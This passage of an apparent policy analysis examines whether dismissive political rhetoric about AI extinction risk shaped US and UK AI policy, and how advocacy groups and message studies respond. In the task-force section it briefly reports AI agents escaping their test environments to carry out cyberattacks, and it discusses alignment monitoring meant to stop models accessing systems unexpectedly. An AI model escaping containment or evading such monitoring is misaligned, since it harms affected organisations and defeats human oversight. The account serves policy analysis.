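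Republicans also hear conflicting messages about AI from their own side, as Fox viewers did about Covid in early 2020. Steve Bannon wants to prohibit superintelligence, John Kennedy would act on a 1% risk, and Josh Hawley wants compulsory testing. An experiment that showed Republicans only Trump's post would probably overstate the post's effect on people who also listen to Bannon.

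## Whether dismissive language changes policy

Trump's dismissive language could change AI policy in three ways, even if it doesn't change what Republicans believe about AI. It could keep extinction off the agenda, since few legislators want to hold a hearing on something their leaders call a hoax. It could make officials and legislators afraid to raise the danger. It could also change how rules are framed, so that a law about losing control of AI becomes a law about hackers or foreign spies.

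All three are hard to prove. Governments usually have several reasons for rejecting a rule, and nobody can count the bills that legislators were too nervous to draft. But people can compare the critics' language with decision-makers' stated reasons and later actions.

### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to make developers of the largest AI models plan for catastrophes. The bill would have required them to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and to be able to turn off any model they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held developers liable if a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

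The technology trade group Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, accusing legislators of acting on "science fiction fantasies" and saying it had more in common with *Blade Runner* or *The Terminator* than with the real world (Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*). According to KQED, many people in the industry who called the worries science fiction had raised safety concerns themselves.

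Others gave reasons for opposing the bill. An industry coalition called the harms "entirely theoretical" in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. That is true, but the same reasoning would rule out any law meant to prevent a first disaster. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken America's lead. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from California, made the distraction argument in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, saying the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and neglected harms such as deepfakes and discrimination. She also pointed out that the standard tests developers would need to comply did not yet exist.

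Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he agreed with Wiener that the state shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he didn't call the danger science fiction. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. The Decoder reports that he also thought the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting, and that he wanted regulation to rest on empirical evidence.

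These reasons are much closer to Lofgren's letter than to the jokes about *The Terminator*. Twelve days before the veto, Newsom had asked at a conference in San Francisco which AI risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical. He had evidently picked up the critics' vocabulary, though reasoned sceptics also use the word "hypothetical".

Newsom's stated reasons may not have been the deciding ones. If small models are as dangerous as large ones, that is an argument for a broader bill, and he could have asked for one. The newsletter writer thezvi, in an annotated copy of the veto message, says the bill mostly required companies to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it. Supporters tended to blame lobbying. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill, describes Andreessen Horowitz's campaign against it as the most public but perhaps not the most influential. It also reports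 suspicions that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, opposed the bill partly to hurt Wiener, a possible rival to her daughter. Time reported that most Californians supported the bill in polls, so public opinion doesn't explain the veto.

The ridicule did not stop California from legislating on catastrophic AI risk. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The law lists a model escaping its developer's control as one possible route to catastrophe, but it has no equivalent of SB 1047's shutdown requirement or outside audits. Opponents therefore got a weaker law on the same subject, but lobbying over costs would have produced that too.

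### Two institutes change their names

Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child abuse images, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

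JD Vance had mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris three days earlier. The new name was probably not a response to his speech, because a government is unlikely to plan a new name and a new criminal misuse team in three days. But the Trump administration had already made clear that it disliked the word "safety", and ministers may have had that in mind.

The institute stopped working on bias but continued to study how people might lose control of AI. In July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem at the centre of the extinction warnings. People worried about discrimination therefore lost more from the change than people worried about extinction, who lost little.

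The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In the official announcement, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that people had used "censorship and regulations" for far too long "under the guise of national security". This language is dismissive because it accuses earlier officials of a hidden motive. The center's new duties included examining foreign AI systems and resisting foreign rules that burden American companies.

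However, the institute was still supposed to reach voluntary testing agreements with AI companies and assess whether their models could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. The wording had changed more in its agreements with research partners. In March 2025, new versions had dropped references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and asked partners to reduce "ideological bias" instead. Researchers who wanted to work with the government therefore had to describe their projects differently, and some may have chosen different projects, though nobody seems to have measured how many.

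### Overriding the states

Preempting state laws would limit rules on catastrophic risk more than a new name would, because states have passed most American AI laws. Republicans first tried this in a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on 1 July 2025. Republican lawmakers were promoting preemption again in November, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). That attempt also failed.

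Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a unit whose "sole responsibility" would be challenging state AI laws. States with "onerous" laws would also lose access to some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from Musk's xAI and the Justice Department. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal regulation could implicitly override state laws like Colorado's.

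Dismissive language was part of this campaign. When David Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering in October 2025, he also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy". But the campaign for preemption began before his accusation, since the Senate had rejected the moratorium three months earlier. Supporters of preemption mainly argue that companies can't comply with fifty sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, a figure that depends on the group's own assumptions.

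Most voters did not support preemption either. In a survey for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, 62% of voters thought states should be free to regulate AI in businesses and homes (Toscano and Stone, 2026, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*).

The main bill in the House shows how much the argument had changed by the end of 2026. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The version they introduced on 23 July, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new duties on developers of the largest models in the areas of risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.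 These areas matter most to someone worried about extinction. Laws protecting children, for example, would survive.

On 19 November Trahan proposed to reverse the effect through what she calls "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would stand and only weaker ones would be overridden. She may also add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Three days later the bipartisan National Governors Association asked Congress to handle national and international risks but leave states room to govern how people use AI, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

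Two years of complaints about fear-mongering did not remove catastrophic risk from the national debate over state laws. The risk was more prominent in Trahan's November 2026 proposal than in the original FRONTIER Act, though the Democrats' election victory was probably a major reason.

### Renaming AI "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the text. The order applies to letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Under it, the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms. The order does not apply to statutes, and agencies don't have to change existing regulations or contracts.

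Trump told reporters that "Artificial Intelligence is like fake news", apparently because both names suggest that something isn't real (Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*). Salon reports that Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, approved of dropping "artificial" for much the same reason, saying that nobody wants an artificial sweetener. In a later post, Trump wrote that the White House considers anyone who uses the old term "THE ENEMY!" At the time, the government's site still had the address ai.gov, and si.gov led to an error page.

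A writer at Talking Points Memo argues that when the White House uses the new name and presents superintelligence as something America should lead in, people stop asking whether to build it and start asking how to win the race. Campaigners spent years using "superintelligence" for a future system that might kill everyone, but Trump now uses it for products people already have. If that usage catches on, the warning that "superintelligence is coming" will no longer sound alarming.

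There is a good case that Trump's order changes little. It defines "super intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, so companies' legal duties stay the same. Air Force Materiel Command, which develops and buys the Air Force's equipment, adopted the new term but still tells its staff to follow the Pentagon's 2021 guidance on responsible AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*. The command's "Super Intelligence Implementation Plan" is dated 1 September, four weeks before the order, so somebody probably retitled an existing plan.

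The name could also backfire, because anyone who looks up "superintelligence" will find decades of writing about how it might go wrong, including *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A pollster could test which effect is stronger by asking half of a sample whether they support a ban on "superintelligence" and the other half whether they support a ban on "AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task". If the new name has made superintelligence sound ordinary, support should be lower in the first group. Repeating the test every few months would show whether the gap was growing.

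The order could have a more practical effect on legislation. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence". If Congress adopted a definition that covered all AI, a bill to ban superintelligence would sound like a bill to ban chatbots. Bernie Sanders's bill defines the term itself, which would protect it in court, but opponents could still describe it in campaign advertisements as a ban on chatbots.

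### The accord and the task force

Trump signed a second document that day, a voluntary accord with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk, and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent outside auditor, and a committee of each company's board to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the text includes the statement that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

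Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes this as sticking to self-regulation. The companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to take them. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the government should put "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents. Amodei said after the meeting that the technology had "very real risks" and that ways to address them were still under discussion.

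On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. He said it would consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The force started work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline and told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

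In November, two months after Trump called fears about AI a hoax, the force met to discuss cyberattacks by AI agents that had escaped from their test environments. IBTimes UK reports that its members wanted banks, energy firms and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fearing legal trouble. Emil Michael, the vice chair, described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, but the administration announced no compulsory reporting. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks was due to lapse in early December.

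Officials met the accord's signatories on 3 December and set dates for the companies to act, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of the year, each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, each company should have minimum standards for its controls, and its board committee should aim to have met. The White House said the controls would monitor "the alignment of models" so that the models don't "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

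Trump's posts rejected the idea of AI taking over the world, and nobody at the White House has said that it might. But a government has reason to monitor alignment only if AI could act against its makers' aims, which is a modest version of the worry that Trump dismissed.

The Justice Department described the danger differently. On 5 November it announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate its work on AI. The founding memorandum lists the threats as foreign states, international criminal groups, and people or companies committing fraud or other crimes, all of which involve people misusing AI (Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)). The department kept its existing priorities under the new name. The task force took over the work of an AI unit that the department had announced in January, and it will advise on laws that promote AI "without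 burdensome regulation".

### Whether officials are afraid to speak

The administration was divided over AI even on the day of the "hoax" posts. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) cites a report in The Atlantic that Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seemed open to regulation, while Lutnick wanted the government to stay out of the way. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, had cut ties with Anthropic after it refused to drop safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous killing. Trump mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel" and signed the accord with him two weeks later.

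The accord is closer to what Wiles and Bessent reportedly favoured than to Lutnick's position. If Trump's mockery had silenced the officials who wanted oversight, they probably would not have got even a voluntary agreement. Hegseth punished Anthropic by breaking with it, but he did so because the company refused to change its safeguards. The punishment had not stopped Amodei from warning about the dangers of AI.

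Republicans in Congress also kept talking, including at least a dozen who spoke to MS NOW. In November, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, became one of three chairs of the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a new cross-party group in the House. Its members chose a name containing both "AI", the term that Trump said would make them the enemy, and "safety", the word that the British and American institutes had dropped. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members had joined.

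In Utah, the White House seems to have affected an AI bill by objecting to it, not by ridiculing it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed the bill in 2026. It would have required AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Axios reported in February that the White House had told Utah's legislative leaders it opposed the bill, and Fiefia later withdrew it. He plans to bring it back, and at a panel in Washington on 1 December he criticised the three-year preemption, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

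These examples all involve people who spoke, so they can't show how many others kept quiet. Researchers could confidentially survey congressional staff about whether their members had dropped a statement or bill on extinction risk, and why. Nobody seems to have published such a survey.

### Lobbying, China and a dislike of regulation

The clearest case of outside influence on the administration's rules came before the "hoax" posts. In May 2026 Politico obtained a draft executive order that would have given the government 90 days to examine advanced AI models before their release. Trump put off signing it. Craig McDonogh, a consultant cited by PPC Land, attributes the delay to objections from the industry, including from Sacks. Under the order Trump signed on 2 June, which Defense One (2026) called a "business-friendlier version", the government asks for about a month's access. Anthropic,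 OpenAI and Google all praised the order, Fortune (2026) reports.

Lobbying explains this change better than ridicule does. Opponents objected specifically to delay, and the number of days fell by two-thirds. If officials had thought the danger imaginary, they would have had no reason to ask for access. Industry groups don't always win, though. In 2026, Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that the Computer & Communications Industry Association had asked him to veto.

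Competition with China appears in nearly every argument against regulating AI, from the fight over SB 1047 to Trump's remark on 29 September that "we're leading by a lot". Whether the argument changes policy is less clear. The week before that remark, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents, although Trump said afterwards, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." People who already oppose regulation also have a reason to mention China, so the argument may be used to justify opposition as often as it causes it.

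A general dislike of regulation explains much of the rest. Trump rescinded Biden's AI order in January 2025, about 20 months before he called the danger a hoax. Even in the June 2026 order, which expanded the government's access to AI models, he refused to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" (Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026)). The insults can't have caused policies that came before them, but they may be a way of defending those policies after events made that harder.

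### How closely words and actions match

If rhetoric drove policy, the administration should have done least about AI's dangers after September 2026, when its language was harshest.

| Date | What Trump or his officials said | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| January–February 2025 | The future won't be won by "hand-wringing about safety" | Rescinded Biden's AI order |
| December 2025 | National policy should be "minimally burdensome" | Ordered a unit to challenge state AI laws |
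| June 2026 | They refuse to "stifle" innovation | Asked for access to advanced models before release |
| 14 September 2026 | AI destroying humanity is a "hoax" | Announced no new policy |
| 29 September 2026 | "I will never stifle the growth" of AI | Signed the voluntary accord and renamed AI |
| October 2026 | Companies must "take responsibility" | Told AI companies to report incidents |
| 3 December 2026 | Controls will monitor "the alignment of models" | Set dates for auditors and internal controls |

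The administration's words and actions on AI risk matched well in 2025. After that, it paid more attention to what AI models might do by themselves, even as Trump became more scornful of the people warning about it. The most obvious reason is the Hugging Face attack, since a hacked company is hard to dismiss. Another reason was the midterms, which were five weeks away when Trump signed the accord. In a Quinnipiac poll, 71% of people wanted stricter guardrails on AI, according to Hindustan Times.

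Trump's language was a better guide to the kind of measure he would accept. His remarks at the All-In Summit allowed for caution but not for stopping an industry, and everything his administration did that autumn fits that. It asked companies to hire auditors, but did not set a penalty for refusing or limit what they could build. That is more than the word "hoax" alone would have led a reader to expect, though less than the White House statement of 3 December might suggest on its own. The companies are only morally obliged to keep the promises they made in the accord, and its January deadlines will show whether they do.

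## How advocacy groups respond, and what is known to persuade

Campaigners who want binding rules on AI disagree about whether to mention extinction. Some think people have to hear the worst case in plain words, because nothing milder would justify a measure as drastic as an international ban. Others think mentioning extinction puts people off. They would rather talk about jobs, children or hostile governments, and hope that the laws people demand on those subjects will also make extinction less likely.

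### Plain words and concrete harms

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, is probably the bluntest group about extinction risk. Its president, Nate Soares, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a June 2025 essay, Soares urged people who work on AI policy to state their fears openly. He argued that listeners can tell when a speaker is ashamed of a view and react worse to it. PauseAI, a protest movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, also talks openly about extinction and wants an international halt to the most powerful AI.

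ControlAI tells lawmakers about the risk "without mincing words", according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). A worldwide ban on superintelligence would take money, diplomacy and years of attention from many governments, and Andrea argues that they will commit these only if they understand what the ban is for. ControlAI also says on its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, that top experts consider the extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". That goes beyond the one-sentence statement of 2023, which didn't say the two were equally dangerous.

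The Seismic Foundation takes the opposite approach. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work there, accept that AI could cause human extinction but advise campaigners to start with harms people already recognise. For example, parents alarmed by suicides linked to chatbots might demand testing before release, independent audits and legal liability for AI companies. The same rules could later apply to more dangerous models. They admit that legislators might stop at parental controls, which would not reduce the risk of extinction.

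The AI Policy Institute's purpose is to reduce "catastrophic risks posed by superintelligence", but it leads with milder language when it addresses politicians. Its *New Polling* reports surveys of 2,830 likely voters in ten competitive House districts and 3,969 in eight states with competitive Senate races, held in January and February 2026. In both surveys, 81% preferred "guardrails", while 8% and 6% respectively wanted no regulation. The choice was lopsided because people who favour light rules were unlikely to pick "no regulation". The institute also stressed keeping AI out of the hands of enemies, a goal voters can share without having heard of superintelligence.

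Some campaigners concentrate on conservatives. The Alliance for a Better Future talks to them about children, jobs and national security. The Future of Life Institute kept its message but recruited Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck for its October 2025 statement. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* describes this as an attempt to appeal to Trump's MAGA movement. Using conservative messengers makes sense given Engagious's message test, in which warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei did not move conservatives. But nobody seems to have tested whether Bannon or Beck persuades them better.

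Wiblin hosts the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to work on problems such as AI risk. After the November elections, he suggested in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* starting with measures that both parties already like, including stopping China from stealing AI models, tightening controls on chip exports and protecting whistleblowers. A senator who thinks the idea of AI causing extinction is absurd could still vote for all of these. Trump might also accept them, though he could veto a stronger law.

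### Answering "doomer" and "hoax"

People who warn about AI have handled the label "doomer" in different ways. Liron Shapira more or less adopted it when he named his podcast *Doom Debates*. Amodei applied it to other people, which kept it an insult. ControlAI tends to ignore the word and quote Nobel laureates and company heads, who are hard to dismiss as cranks. But quoting executives invites David Sacks's reply that they profit from the alarm.

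ControlAI did not soften its language after Trump's posts of 14 September 2026. That week Andrea Miotti, who runs the group, published *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* on the website of the British radio station LBC. He criticised the company heads for asking too little, arguing that merely slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". He stressed that a ban would not cover other AI, including AI for defence and economic competition. This answers people who think anyone worried about extinction must be against technology.

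Miotti also cited JD Vance's remark to AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop", as a sign of growing support for a ban. Quoting the vice-president is a sensible way to reach Republicans who don't want to contradict Trump. But it makes Vance sound like more of an ally than he was. He and Trump had both rejected calls for tighter government controls, according to Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax*.

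Others argued that the executives' sincerity doesn't matter. Evan Greer of Fight for the Future told people to distrust the billionaires but believe the warning anyway. The British Labour MP Darren Jones wrote an open letter asking the United Nations to intervene. He argued that governments must step in whether or not the companies' warnings are genuine, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. If the executives are telling the truth, their products are dangerous, and if they are lying, they shouldn't be trusted with safety. If MIRI, PauseAI or the Seismic Foundation replied to Trump directly, the replies got little coverage.

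### ControlAI's campaign in the British Parliament

ControlAI began writing to British politicians in late 2024 without knowing any of them. lgonza and a co-author, whose organisation works with ControlAI, describe a "funnel" that leads from a first message to a briefing, a signature, a public statement and finally action in Parliament. ControlAI had between 9 and 15 full-time staff, about three of whom worked on British politicians.

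By 5 May 2026 the three of them had held more than 160 meetings, or about three a month each. Of the politicians who didn't already support the campaign when briefed, 48.5% later signed its statement. By that date the statement had 125 signatories, 93 of them MPs or peers at Westminster and 32 from the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In August the home page still gave the number as "over 125", so recruitment had apparently slowed.

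A conversion rate of nearly half is high for a subject that many of these politicians had never heard of, though those who agree to a meeting are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the email. Blunt briefings can win signatures, but ControlAI didn't try a different message on some of the politicians, so it is unclear whether a briefing about cyberattacks would have won more.

Even at that rate, about 160 meetings would have produced only about 80 signatures. The other 45 or so must have come another way, such as from politicians who signed by email. Messages from the public led to few of them. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which led to an estimated 5 to 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

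lgonza and the co-author call the campaign one of the fastest they found in recent British politics. They compare it with eight others, including Zero Hour, which collected 192 MPs and 54 peers for a climate and nature bill in about five and a half years. That is about 45 politicians a year, against ControlAI's 94. The comparison looks different for MPs alone. ControlAI's Westminster supporters are split almost evenly between the two houses, so it had about 46 MPs after 16 months. That is about 35 a year, the same as Zero Hour. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in a single year.

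ControlAI had a harder start than Zero Hour or the People's Pledge. Parliament had already declared a climate emergency when Zero Hour began, and before the People's Pledge existed, polls showed that 61% of the public wanted a referendum. It is therefore impressive that ControlAI kept pace with Zero Hour among MPs. Its faster overall rate comes from peers, who never face an election, and from members of the devolved legislatures, who have little say over national security.

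The British statement attributes the extinction claim to other people and doesn't mention a ban, so a signature shows only that a politician will publicly back a warning about AI and a call for binding regulation. California Insider misread this kind of attribution in *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*, which carries a correction for saying that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed ControlAI's campaign, when they had only signed the 2023 statement that the campaign quotes.

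ControlAI asks for more in other countries than in Britain. The German version of its *Campaign Statement* mentions "an extinction risk on par with nuclear war" and calls for a prohibition. It also says that Canada should negotiate the treaty, which suggests that someone hastily adapted the Canadian text. The German page names one supporter, Matthias David Mieves, while the milder British statement has over 125. However, the German campaign is newer and has only one staff member.

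Public statements are better evidence of what a politician believes. Des Browne, a former defence secretary who supports the campaign, wrote in a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, that superintelligence "could extinguish humanity" and that governments should prohibit it (Browne, 2026). Hunt, a Labour peer, wants Britain to lead a pause, as heargues in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that the former Labour MP Luciana Berger is leading ControlAI's push in the Lords to have AI recognised as a security threat. These peers' statements can't all be credited to the campaign, since some of them may have been worried before anyone briefed them.

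Supporters then acted in Parliament, through the two Lords debates and amendment NC12. On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. It would ban superintelligence in Britain, restrict the "precursors" that developers might use to build it, and require the government to seek an international ban. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to ask him to support the bill. That is fewer than the 93 who had signed the milder statement by May, perhaps because some signatories want regulation but not a ban.

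Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that ControlAI's bill defines superintelligence as any AI system able to seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. A very good hacking program that could disable police computers might fit this definition, even if it outperformed people at nothing else. The definition does not mention human extinction. ControlAI uses its bluntest language in briefings and articles, milder language in the statement it asks British politicians to sign, and the language of national security in its bill.

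The government said a ban was not the right approach, and it had also rejected a kill switch for AI. The bill was due for its second reading, the first full debate on its principles, on 13 November, but Mondaq did not expect it to get much further without the government's support. Private members' bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. In December 2025, when ControlAI passed 100 signatories, the technology department told The Epoch Times that AI was "already regulated in the UK".

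Progress may be slow partly because ControlAI mostly meets backbenchers, while the AI industry meets ministers. According to official records analysed by lgonza and the co-author, AI companies and their allies had at least 530 meetings about AI with British ministers between late 2024 and the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one. The records don't show what anyone said, and ministers have good reasons to meet a large industry. But a ban would need ministers' support to pass, and they hear about AI mainly from the people who build it.

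ControlAI is trying the same method abroad. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. Parliament also held hearings on superintelligence, where Miotti and a MIRI representative testified. In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress and employees of more than 90 congressional offices over a similar period. The group has since shared a draft bill with offices in both parties.

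### What happens when people hear the warning

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave to the same anonymous survey before and after an event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Soares, who is MIRI's president and co-wrote the paper, spoke for 13 minutes about why AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

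They adapted AI Impacts' question about existential risk and told people to assume that companies could proceed largely unimpeded. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so it could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of another. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one.

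People who knew least about the subject changed their minds most:

| Familiarity with the subject before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among experts comes from only two people and may mean nothing. The pattern among the rest is consistent with the arguments being new to some listeners and familiar to others. People also became slightly surer of their answers. Agreement with the 2023 statement rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

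This audience was very unlike the general public. They had chosen to attend an evening talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and even before it began their median estimate was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. There was no control group, so some of the change could come from answering the same questions twice or from politeness to a speaker who was still in the room. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, perhaps because the talk bored or annoyed them. If none of them changed their minds, the mean rise would shrink from about six points to about four. There was also no follow-up survey a month later to show whether the change lasted.

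Another experiment tested frightening articles on people who had not sought them out. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that it "thinks", changes readers' views of it. They recruited Americans through Prolific and had one group read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and other serious harms. One excerpt warned that AI might soon rival "the immense power of nuclear weapons". The researchers included this group to check that a single reading session could change people's views, and analysed 97 people's answers.

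After reading the packet, people viewed AI's effect on society more negatively. Their answers fitted a real change more than 100,000 times better than no change. They also became less confident that testing can make AI safe, though the evidence for this was weaker, at about 37 to 1. It is weakened further because the questions about testing were different before and after, which could explain some of the change. The result on losing control of AI, the belief closest to the extinction warning, was inconclusive.

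The packet also covered other serious harms, so it is hard to say which part worked. It may have lowered people's opinion of AI in general without changing their beliefs about extinction. In the main experiment, describing AI in human terms made little or no difference to readers' immediate views. This suggests that campaigners should worry more about the content of their message than about phrases such as "digital minds". However, Hou and colleagues warn that years of such language might have effects that would not show up in one session.

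Earlier work by the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, had similar results. In a study published in 2023, Alexia Georgiadis surveyed Americans and Dutch people before and after showing them articles or videos about the danger of AI, and more of them named AI as a possible cause of human extinction afterwards. The organisation reported that, among Americans who had not seen any of this material, about 7% named AI in late 2022 and about 12% did in April 2023. These studies are now mostly of historical interest, because few people had come across the idea in 2022 and many have since.

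Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are better evidence than any of these because they compared readers of extinction headlines with a control group. They also found a modest rise in concern. People who hear the warning probably become somewhat more worried, at least for an hour or so. None of these studies measured whether the worry lasted or whether anyone acted on it.

### Seismic's ranking of messages

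The Seismic Foundation wanted to know which messages would make people act, so Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025. They tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the one in each set that was most likely, and the one least likely, to make them do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative.

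Of the six themes, jobs came first and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second last in most groups. People aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth, so the claim in the paper's abstract that it was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics" is wrong.

The choice format is a strength, because people who rate messages one at a time tend to rate them all highly. But it only ranks the messages against each other, so the results would look the same whether all 18 made people more likely to sign a petition or none did. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. Without one badly received message about an AI therapist, mental health would have scored about zero, the middle of the scale.

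People were also only predicting how they would act. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs, its winning theme, but rarely saw them as a reason for political action. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain. ControlAI has evidence of actual behaviour. By January 2026, more than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States had used its tools to send their lawmakers over 160,000 messages about extinction. But these people had found ControlAI and been convinced by it. Nobody knows how many people would have written about jobs or children if a similar campaign had asked them to.

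The local votes against data centres in 2026 support Seismic's view that concrete harms mobilise people. They give less support to the second half of its plan, in which anger about everyday harms leads to rules that also prevent catastrophe, because blocking a data centre does not make AI models safer. Seismic also ran its test nine months before the attack on Hugging Face, and that attack may have made loss of control seem less abstract.

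### Fear, helplessness and ridicule

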